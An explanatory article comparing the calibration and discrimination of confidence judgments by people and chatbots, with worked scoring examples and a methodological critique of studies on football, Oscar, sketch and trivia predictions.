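# Confidence judgments of language models and people compared: calibration and discrimination under different kinds of uncertainty

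## Calibration, discrimination and two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence judgment is a stated probability that one's own answer is correct. A quiz player makes one by answering "Lima" and adding "80% sure", as does a language model (a program such as ChatGPT, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) when it gives a percentage after a user asks how sure it is. A judgment can also cover a whole set of answers, as when a student leaves an exam expecting 14 right out of 20. Psychologists class both kinds as metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, and have collected such judgments from people since the nineteenth century. Comparisons with language models are recent because chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022.

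A stated confidence matters because an answer alone gives little sign of how far to trust it. The Psychonomic Society's podcast episode *The overconfidence of LLMs* opens with two friends on a trivia team who shout different answers, and the team writes down the one from the friend who seems surer. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a set of five experiments with chatbots and people, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) explain that listeners use a speaker's confidence to decide how much to revise their own beliefs. Users of a model may depend heavily on its confidence. People who know little about a subject are worse at judging anyone else's expertise in it, as Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial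 Intelligence*, users rely on a model most when it expresses high confidence on a topic where their own is low.

Two separate properties determine whether a confidence judgment deserves trust. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, three quarters of the answers that a calibrated judge marks 75% are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

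### How the two come apart

A judge who attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated. A listener knows how often to expect an error, but not which answers to double-check. If a judge instead attaches 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, a listener who knows this pattern can pick out every error, but one who takes 99% at face value will accept all the wrong answers.

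Real judges show a milder split between calibration and discrimination. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) had volunteers study pairs of words and, after each pair, estimate their chance of later recalling the second word from the first. As they practised the same list, their recall rose faster than their estimates, so they became underconfident and their calibration got worse. Yet their estimates got better at distinguishing the pairs they would recall from those they would not. Steyvers and Peters show a similar split for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. The model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy. One property therefore can't be inferred from the other, and Cash and colleagues complain that much of the earlier work on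 language models measured only one, often without a human group for comparison.

Inconsistent terminology makes calibration and discrimination easier to confuse. Cash and colleagues call calibration "absolute" metacognitive accuracy and discrimination "relative" metacognitive accuracy, or resolution. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use "metacognitive accuracy" without an adjective as a name for discrimination, along with "sensitivity" and "reliability", although in forecasting "reliability" refers to calibration. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, list the AUROC among "typical calibration measures", although it measures only discrimination. When a paper calls a model well calibrated, it helps to check which statistic the claim is based on.

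### Ten answers scored by hand

Suppose judges A and B give the same answers to ten questions, six right and four wrong, and differ only in how confident they are in their answers.

| Question | Answer | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 50% | 80% |
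| 7 | wrong | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 80% |

Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy. A's mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so A is not overconfident. B's mean confidence is 87.5%, so B is overconfident by 27.5 percentage points.

Cash and colleagues also use a version for whole sets called the calibration error, which is the absolute difference between a judge's estimated and actual scores. If B guessed at the end that nine answers were right, B's calibration error would be three. Taking the absolute value stops opposite mistakes from cancelling. If everyone in a group scores six, but half expected eight and half expected four, the average overconfidence is zero and the average calibration error is two.

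The expected calibration error (ECE) works on the single answers. Sort them into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of all N answers:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

With one bin per stated confidence value, A is right on three of four answers at 75% and three of six at 50%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in both bins, so A's ECE is zero. B is right on all five answers at 95%, a gap of 0.05, and on one of five at 80%, a gap of 0.60. B's ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325.

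The Brier score does not require bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

For A, the three right answers at 75% contribute 0.0625 each, the wrong one at 75% contributes 0.5625, and the six at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.25 and the score is 0.225. For B, the five right answers at 95% contribute 0.0025 each and the right one at 80% contributes 0.04. The four wrong ones at 80% contribute 0.64 each. The total is 2.6125 and the score is 0.261.

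Forecasters like the Brier score because it rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance q of being right, a judge who states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so stating a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse. The second term does not depend on p.

Grouping the answers by stated value splits the score into three parts, where a is overall accuracy:

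Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Reliability is calculated like the ECE, but with squared differences instead of absolute ones, and despite its name, a higher value is worse. Resolution increases as the accuracies at different confidence levels move further from the overall accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on overall accuracy. A's score is 0 − 0.015 + 0.24, and B's is 0.181 − 0.160 + 0.24.

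That leaves the type 2 AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number right × number wrong)

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. For A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12. Counting each tie as half gives 15/24 = 0.625. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 4, which gives 22/24 = 0.917. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

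Fleming and Lau describe how to draw the curve, using each confidence level as a cut-off. The hit rate is the proportion of all right answers that were given with confidence at or above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the same proportion for wrong answers. Each pair of rates is one point on the plot. For B, the hit rate is five sixths and the false-alarm rate is 0 at the 95% cut-off, and both rates are 1 at the 80% cut-off. The area under the line through these points is again 0.917. "Type 2" refers to the task of judging whether one's own answers are right, as opposed to the type 1 task of answering the questions.

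| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.275 |
| ECE, one bin per value | 0 | 0.325 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.261 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.625 | 0.917 |

A is much better calibrated than B and has a slightly better Brier score, but B discriminates much better. B's poor calibration is also easier to correct than A's poor discrimination. A listener who had learned from experience to read B's 95% as 100% and B's 80% as 20% would bring B's Brier score on these answers down to 0.08. No relabelling of A's two numbers can bring its score below 0.225, because they carry too little information about which answers are right.

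### What each measure misses

A judge who gave 60% confidence to all ten answers, six of which were correct, would score zero on both overconfidence and ECE, but a listener couldn't use those ratings to tell which answers were correct.

Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all of B's answers go into one bin from 80% to 100%, the ECE drops from 0.325 to 0.275, because the slight underconfidence at 95% offsets some of the overconfidence at 80%. The effect can be much larger. Suppose a judge C gives 50% confidence to five answers, all right, and 70% to five others, only one of which is right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so C's ECE is zero with a single bin, but it is 0.5 with two. The resolution term of C's Brier score is 0.16, as high as B's, even though C is more confident in the group of answers that is mostly wrong. C's AUROC does show this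 inversion, because at 0.08 it is far below the chance level of 0.5.

Luck affects all the calibration measures when there are few questions. Suppose a judge has exactly a 60% chance of answering each of ten unrelated questions correctly, and so estimates a score of six. The actual score will differ from that estimate by 1.2 questions on average. A calibration error of one or two out of ten is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and calibration errors are hard to compare between studies with different numbers of questions.

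The Brier score reflects both how much a judge knows and how well the judge's confidence matches that knowledge. A judge who gets nine out of ten answers right and attaches 90% to every answer gets a Brier score of 0.09, far better than A or B, even though the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The advantage comes from knowing more answers. Splitting the score into its components only partly separates the two, because the resolution a judge can achieve also depends on how much the judge knows.

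The AUROC ignores the level of confidence, so the judge with 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones gets a perfect 1. Fleming and Lau prefer it to simple correlations between confidence and accuracy because a general tendency towards high or low confidence distorts the correlations but not the AUROC. However, the AUROC rises with skill at the task. Fleming and Lau explain why with an extreme case. Someone performing at chance on a two-choice task gets half the answers right by luck and has no information that could distinguish the lucky answers from the errors. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of discrimination on existing data from people, found that many depended strongly on task performance, and concluded that none is perfect. Measures of metacognitive efficiency are meant to remove this dependence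 by comparing discrimination with what the judge's skill makes possible.

Ties and pooling also affect the AUROC. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models, asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, used just three values for more than three quarters of their responses. Each tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a correct ranking, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Averaging the AUROCs of A and B gives 0.77, but pooling their twenty answers and computing a single AUROC gives 0.64, because this also compares A's right answers at 75% with B's wrong ones at 80%. People differ widely in how they use a percentage scale, so a pooled AUROC can make a group look worse at discrimination than its typical member is.

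### Human overconfidence before language models

Fleming and Lau quote the early psychologist Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally go together but that confidence is "not a reliable index of accuracy". Later research mostly agreed and, in Cash and colleagues' summary, found that people tend to be overconfident in most domains. The degree of overconfidence depends on the task and on how people are asked. Several studies reviewed by Fox and Ülkümen (2011) in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* found people overconfident about single answers to general-knowledge questions but underconfident when they later estimated what share of those answers was right. The same review cites Ronis and Yates, who report more overconfidence on general knowledge than on upcoming basketball games. People also tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Expertise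 helps somewhat. The commentary *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) cites work in which specialists in climate science, statistics and investment were less overconfident than laypeople, though in other fields experts judge themselves no more accurately than novices do. People usually estimate their score better after a task than before it.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

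The basketball result suggests that it may matter what a judge is unsure about. Aleatory uncertainty concerns something that cannot be known at the time of judgment, such as the result of a coin flip or of next week's match between Norway and Sweden. Epistemic uncertainty concerns something that could be known but that the judge does not fully know, such as whether France is larger than Spain or whether the answer one has just written on an exam is right. In Fox and Ülkümen's account, a judge facing pure aleatory uncertainty thinks about the relative frequencies of a class of possible outcomes and attributes the uncertainty to chance. A judge facing pure epistemic uncertainty thinks about a single case that is either true or false and attributes the uncertainty to missing information. Looking things up reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the best one can do about aleatory uncertainty is learn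 the odds. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* argues that people distinguish the two intuitively.

Most real questions involve both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen give the example of the 2011 American raid on a compound in Pakistan. Barack Obama put the chance that Osama bin Laden was there at about 55 to 45. That uncertainty was epistemic, since bin Laden either was there or was not. Even if he was there, the raid could fail because a machine broke down or the defenders fought well, and that uncertainty was largely aleatory. The kind of uncertainty can also change while the judge's information stays the same. Before someone draws a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls, its colour is a matter of chance. Once the ball is in a closed hand, its colour is a fact the guesser does not know, but the guesser should still give red a probability of 50%.

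The two kinds of uncertainty have proved hard to define exactly and to measure separately. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review in ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference, describes definitions that contradict each other. Suppose a learner knows that a coin lands either always heads or always tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that still fit. The review also reports tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that estimate each kind separately. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

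Chatbots further complicate the distinction because they can ask questions. If a user's request is ambiguous and the chatbot must answer at once, the ambiguity is irreducible, but if it may ask what the user meant, the same ambiguity is reducible and therefore epistemic. The review cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who had noticed the same thing in engineering and concluded that modellers choose the label to show which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The distinction is still useful for sorting experiments, but only as a matter of degree. A football forecast depends on injuries and past form, which a judge can look up, and on bounces that nobody can foresee. Cash and colleagues therefore describe their tasks as primarily aleatory or primarily epistemic.

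Aleatory uncertainty limits discrimination as a matter of arithmetic. In a season where half the games have a favourite with a 60% chance of winning and half have one with an 80% chance, a judge might know these odds exactly, always pick the favourite and state the true chance. That judge would be right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but would have a type 2 AUROC of only about 0.62. A quiz player who knows half the answers to a two-choice quiz, guesses the other half and can tell which are the guesses would be right 75% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. A low AUROC on future events may therefore be weak evidence about a judge's self-knowledge.

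### The cues behind a confidence judgment

The usual argument for why the kind of uncertainty should affect people and language models differently starts from Koriat's account of how people arrive at their estimates. Koriat proposed that people infer them from cues, much as one might infer a suitcase's weight from its size, rather than reading the strength of a memory directly, as an older view held. On this account, the inference is only as good as the match between the cues and whatever determines success.

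Koriat sorts the cues into three kinds. Intrinsic cues are features of the task or material that make it look easy or hard, such as how closely two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues are features of the conditions, such as how often or how long someone has studied an item. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of answering, such as how quickly something came to mind or how familiar it felt. People give intrinsic cues too much weight relative to extrinsic ones. In an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan that Koriat describes, participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled them twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but had predicted the opposite. Mnemonic cues have the advantage of reflecting both the material and the conditions, because both change how it feels to retrieve an answer.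 Koriat attributes the improved discrimination of practised learners to a shift towards these cues.

Cash and Oppenheimer apply the scheme to chatbots. A chatbot should be able to use intrinsic cues, because they rest on statistical regularities in its training text, such as longer anagrams being harder to solve. It may also be able to use some extrinsic cues, such as a time or word limit, but the effects of delay or fatigue are irrelevant to it. They argue that a chatbot lacks mnemonic cues because it has no feelings of ease or difficulty to consult.

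This last step is the weakest. It is an inference that rests partly on chatbots saying, when asked, that they have no feelings, which is poor evidence about how a system trained to produce plausible text works. A signal could also serve as a mnemonic cue without being felt. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens, the word fragments it produces one after another, generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. The process of answering therefore evidently carries some information about whether the answer is right, but this doesn't show how far the stated confidence draws on that information.

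Cash and Oppenheimer predict from the missing cues that chatbots should judge their own answers relatively better when the uncertainty is aleatory. Their reasoning is that people reduce epistemic uncertainty largely with mnemonic cues and aleatory uncertainty largely with the other two kinds. They already had results on football games, award shows and drawings when they published the prediction, so the trivia experiments that Cash and colleagues ran in 2025 are the fairer test.

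## Predicting football games and Academy Awards

In the first two of their five experiments, Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict the results of upcoming American football games and Academy Awards. The other three experiments, on sketches and trivia, deal mainly with epistemic uncertainty. The researchers entered every chatbot prompt by hand in the ordinary chat window. They used the most advanced free version of each chatbot with its default settings, because most people encounter chatbots that way. They ran these two experiments between November 2023 and March 2024, so the results describe ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of Google's chatbot (first called Bard, then Gemini), all several generations behind today's models.

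### Ten weeks of football

The football study covered weeks 9 to 18 of the 2023–24 National Football League (NFL) season. Each Tuesday the researchers recruited about 50 new American participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, for a total of 502. Each participant picked the winners of all 12 to 16 games in the coming week. For each game, participants saw the two teams, the venue, and both teams' records and earlier results that season. After each pick they rated the chance that it was right, from 50% ("Toss-Up") to 100% ("Guaranteed"). After the last pick they estimated how many they would get right. They earned one cent per correct pick and ten cents for an accurate estimate of their score, but no bonus for the ratings of single games.

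ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard did the same task once a week, with a spreadsheet of the earlier results. ChatGPT refused to read the spreadsheet in week 18, so there were nine runs of ChatGPT and ten of Bard. Leaving out week 18 for everyone gave similar results.

| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Bard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants or runs | 502 | 9 | 10 |
| Games predicted correctly | 60.6% | 66.4% | 56.7% |
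| Estimated share correct | 58.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | −1.9 | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Calibration error, in percentage points | 15.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, average per participant or run | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Neither chatbot's accuracy differed significantly from the people's. Football games seem hard to predict even with more information. In the blog post *The Final Whistle*, Meyer describes giving three chatbots injury reports and betting lines over an 18-week season and telling them to take some risks. The chatbots picked between 58.7% and 63.8% of 271 games correctly.

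Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news article about the project, that both people and chatbots tended to be overconfident. In the football predictions, only Bard was overconfident, and with ten runs its overconfidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People were slightly underconfident, and ChatGPT's estimates matched its results on average.

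On average, people were less overconfident than Bard but had a larger calibration error, although the difference in calibration error was not statistically significant. The people's average estimate was only 2 points from their average score, while Bard's was 9 points too high. However, the typical person's estimate was off by almost 16 points, compared with 11 for the typical run of Bard. Some of the 502 people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors nearly cancelled in the average. Bard's errors mostly went in the same direction, so few of them cancelled. Calibration error is therefore more relevant to anyone relying on a single person or a single run.

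But with so few games a week, much of that calibration error is due to luck. A judge who had a 66% chance of getting each of 15 games right, and estimated 66% every week, would still be off by nearly 10 percentage points on average. ChatGPT was off by 9.4 points, and its estimates were also nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 12.5 for its scores. The people's estimates had a standard deviation of 17 points, although their scores varied about as much as luck alone would produce. ChatGPT's calibration error was significantly lower than the people's, but it could have achieved this by giving nearly the same sensible estimate every week, without being able to tell which weeks would go well.

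Neither people's confidence nor the chatbots' distinguished well between right and wrong picks. People's pooled AUROC was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.54). ChatGPT's interval ran from 0.45 to 0.65 and Bard's from 0.51 to 0.70. Low values were to be expected because chance limits how high AUROC can be on football games.

### Nine awards

The second study took place on 9 March 2024, the day before the Oscars. The 106 participants predicted the winners in nine categories, such as Best Actor, with five nominees in each. They saw a summary of each film, its Rotten Tomatoes score, its box-office revenue and one fact specific to the category, such as an actor's previous nominations. The confidence scale began at 20%, the chance that a random guess would be right. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each did the task 15 times. This time the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

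| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants or runs | 106 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct predictions out of nine | 3.65 | 5.20 | 6.13 |
| Estimated number correct | 4.29 | 5.83 | 6.13 |
| Overconfidence, in awards | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Calibration error, in awards | 1.66 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, average per participant or run | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

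Both chatbots predicted significantly more winners than the people did. Cash and colleagues call Gemini "perfectly calibrated", which is true of the average over its 15 runs. In a typical run, Gemini's estimate of its own score was still off by 0.8 awards, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Gemini's calibration error was significantly lower than the people's, while ChatGPT's was not.

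The people and ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, an average of 0.64 awards across 106 people and 0.63 across 15 ChatGPT runs. The study's published summary describes only the people as overconfident, because their larger sample made the error statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few runs to detect ChatGPT's overconfidence.

Here too, the forecasters ranked differently on calibration and discrimination. Gemini was the most accurate and the best calibrated, but its confidence separated right picks from wrong ones no better than the people's did. ChatGPT discriminated significantly better than the people. An earlier poster by Cash and colleagues gives the same ordering on another measure, the gamma correlation. Among pairs of one right and one wrong prediction that differ in confidence, gamma is the share in which the right prediction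 had the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong one did. It was 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for both the people and Gemini. The researchers had planned to report gamma in the article too, but dropped it after comments from reviewers.

### Pooled and per-participant AUROC

Both tables give two versions of the AUROC. The pooled version compares every right prediction in a group with every wrong one, whoever made them. The per-participant version compares each person's right predictions only with that same person's wrong ones and averages the results. Psychologists normally use the per-participant version, but Cash and colleagues made it their secondary analysis because a dozen or so predictions are too few to give a reliable figure for one person. *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, a study of visual perception, likewise treats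 separate analysis of each person as the ideal and pooling as an alternative when each has few trials, which in that study meant between 50 and 200 per condition.

Whether AUROC is pooled or calculated per participant matters most for people. Their AUROC rises from 0.52 pooled to 0.62 per participant in football, and from 0.58 to 0.68 for the Oscars. The usual explanation is that people use the confidence scale differently, so pooling compares cautious people's correct picks with bold people's wrong ones. Runs of one chatbot should differ less in this way, and Bard's AUROC in football barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.62.

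Differences in scale use probably can't explain the whole rise, though. Suppose everyone in the football study had an AUROC of 0.62, with bell-shaped distributions of confidence for right and wrong picks. Pooling their ratings would lower this to 0.52 only if average confidence varied about six times as much between people as one person's ratings varied between games. If people's averages had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of a single person's ratings would be only 2.5 points, which is hard to believe on a scale running from toss-up to guaranteed.

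The software may account for some of the rest. The researchers calculated the AUROC with pROC, a package for the statistical language R. The calculation needs a direction, which determines whether high confidence counts as a sign of a right answer or a wrong one. Unless the user sets the direction, pROC chooses it by comparing median confidence for right and wrong picks (Robin, Hainard and colleagues, *R/roc.R*). If someone's median was higher for wrong picks, pROC counts high confidence as a sign of error, and an AUROC of 0.40 becomes 0.60. According to pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, randomized data will therefore produce values above 0.5 on average, and users who resample or randomize data should set the direction themselves.

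With 15 games per person, this effect could be large. If someone got nine games right and six wrong and gave random confidence ratings, their AUROC would average 0.5 with a fixed direction (standard deviation about 0.16) and about 0.61 with the automatic direction (standard deviation about 0.11). The people in the football study averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For nine awards, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while people actually averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

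This resemblance does not establish which setting the researchers used, because their article names the package but not the direction, and heavy use of a few confidence values would also narrow the spread. But it does make a per-participant average of 0.62 weak evidence that people could tell their good football picks from their bad ones. The pooled figures are more reliable on this point because the sign of gamma does not depend on the software's default. The poster reports positive gamma values for both people and chatbots in both studies, between 0.05 and 0.24 in football.

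### Fifteen runs of one chatbot

The statistical tests in both studies treat each run of a chatbot like another participant. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing a model's responses as if they came from independent participants. A person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment provides 40 observations but is still one participant, and roughly the same is true of a model that answers 40 prompts in a session. Separate sessions can count as independent units in a study of how consistently one model behaves, but a claim about chatbots in general needs a sample of chatbots. Lin recommends treating results from only a few models as descriptions of those models.

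The companion paper *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that repeated answers in fresh conversations may well be independent draws from what one model tends to produce. But unlike answers from different people, they all come from the same network with the same training. Counting 1,000 of them as 1,000 participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot asked the same question repeatedly tends to give similar answers, and that a higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) would have made the answers vary more.

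The people's 7,472 football predictions cover only 150 games, with about 50 people predicting each one. ChatGPT's 134 predictions are for 134 different games, because each chatbot run covered a new week. When a clear favourite loses, most of the 50 people predicting that game are wrong at once. The narrow interval for people's AUROC, from 0.51 to 0.54, therefore understates how much that AUROC might change with a different set of games.

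Every person and model predicted the same nine Academy Awards, so ChatGPT's 135 predictions are 15 answers to each of nine questions. If all 15 runs had been identical, they would have contained no more information than one, and the interval around its AUROC of 0.75 should have been nearly four times as wide as the published one (0.67 to 0.83). An interval that wide would include the people's AUROC of 0.58. ChatGPT's scores did vary between runs, so the appropriate width is between these two. Gemini's runs were more alike. If its picks had each been right with an independent probability of 68%, the standard deviation of its scores would have been about 1.4 awards, but it was 0.64, so Gemini must have got largely the same awards right and wrong each time.

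More runs or more people would not solve this. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revisits a mistake that Clark described in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In Clark's example, experimenters test many people on one set of nouns and verbs, then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, although their statistics account only for variation among people. Similarly, 15 runs or 1,500 can show only how ChatGPT-3.5 handled nine awards in March 2024. We would need other years' awards to learn whether it would also have discriminated better than people in a year with fewer or more clear favourites.

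The small numbers also limit what can be concluded from the word "equal", which Cash and colleagues use in their summary tables wherever a test found no significant difference. They label ChatGPT's pooled AUROC in football equal to the people's, but the difference was 0.03, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.13. The interval for ChatGPT's AUROC itself runs from 0.45 to 0.65. It includes values below 0.5, which would mean that ChatGPT tended to be more confident when it was wrong, and values above Bard's 0.60, which the same table marks as marginally better than the people's.

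To show that two judges are equal, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.05, ChatGPT would have to predict about 540 games, or two full NFL seasons, to make the interval narrow enough, even if the observed difference were zero.

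## Recognising sketches and answering obscure factual questions

The other three experiments by Cash and colleagues concern facts that already existed when people and chatbots answered, so a participant who was unsure lacked information that someone else had. In the football and Oscar studies, participants estimated their total score only after making all their picks. In these three experiments, they estimated it both before and after the main round, so the researchers could check whether doing a task helps participants judge how well they did.

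### Sketches, trivia and one university's records

In the sketch experiment, 164 American volunteers played a version of Pictionary. Each saw 25 drawings by one of five amateur artists, who had spent 20 seconds on each drawing. Participants had 15 seconds to guess what each drawing showed (an owl, for instance). The first five drawings were for practice, and participants saw the right answers. They then predicted how many of the remaining 20 they would recognise. They guessed these without feedback, rated their confidence in each guess from 0% to 100%, and finally estimated how many they had got right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash played the same game 30 times each between 16 May and 4 June 2024, with the drawings uploaded as images.

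The trivia experiment had 110 participants and 22 questions, after three practice questions with feedback. Each question asked whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. For example, one asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 major-league season (the number was 69). The researchers chose facts that were hard to look up because finding them meant combining several web pages or counting through a table. Between 17 January and 11 February 2025, they ran four chatbots 100 times each: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5.

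The university experiment took place in March 2025 with another 110 people and the same four chatbots, two of them in newer versions (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7). Its 30 questions were about an unnamed private university in the American Midwest. Ten compared the average grades of sports teams, ten compared students' ratings of courses, and ten were about prices in the campus bookstore. None of the data was publicly available online. Participants estimated their score separately for each set of ten, and the researchers added up the estimates. In both quizzes the confidence scale started at 50%, the chance that a random guess would be right.

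In the table below, "error" is the average calibration error.

| Task and judge | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 sketches: people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
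| 22 trivia questions: people | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 30 university questions: people | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
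| ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

People's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well on the sketches but hardly at all on the quizzes. The quizzes were so hard that people got only 52% of the answers right in each, when random guessing would get 50%. Accuracy that close to chance almost guaranteed an AUROC of about 0.50, so the result is little evidence of how well people know what they know. Discrimination was easier on the sketches because a blind guess is almost never right and people can usually tell whether they have recognised something.

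On the trivia questions, the pooled AUROCs of Sonnet, Gemini and ChatGPT were all significantly higher than people's. But the 100 runs of each chatbot answered the same 22 questions, often in the same way. Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1, compared with the 2.3 expected from independent answers at the same accuracy. As with the Oscars, the published confidence intervals are therefore too narrow. Sonnet's interval was 0.63 to 0.68, but it would be about 0.4 to 0.9 if all its runs had been identical.

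On the university questions, how people rank against the chatbots depends on how AUROC is calculated. Only Gemini beat people on the pooled AUROC, but people's per-participant average was significantly higher than Sonnet's and Haiku's. That advantage may be an artifact of the software. If it set the direction of each AUROC automatically, as pROC does by default, random ratings of 30 answers would average about 0.58 rather than 0.5, and people averaged 0.57. This inflation is smaller when ratings repeat a few values, as chatbots' ratings tend to.

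### Gemini's one sketch in twenty

On average, Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches. It had predicted about ten, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. At that rate, it had probably also missed most or all of the practice sketches, where feedback showed it the right answers. Yet its pooled AUROC was 0.74, not significantly different from the people's 0.79.

The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Suppose a run contains one right guess, rated at 80% confidence, and 19 wrong ones. Five of the wrong guesses are rated at 90% and the other 14 at 65%. The ratings add up to 14.4 expected right answers, but only one answer is right, so the judge is very overconfident. The right guess is still rated higher than 14 of the 19 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 14/19, or 0.74.

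Such a judge's confidence carries some information but would be of little use to a teammate. One who accepted only guesses made with at least 80% confidence would accept six, and five of them would be wrong.

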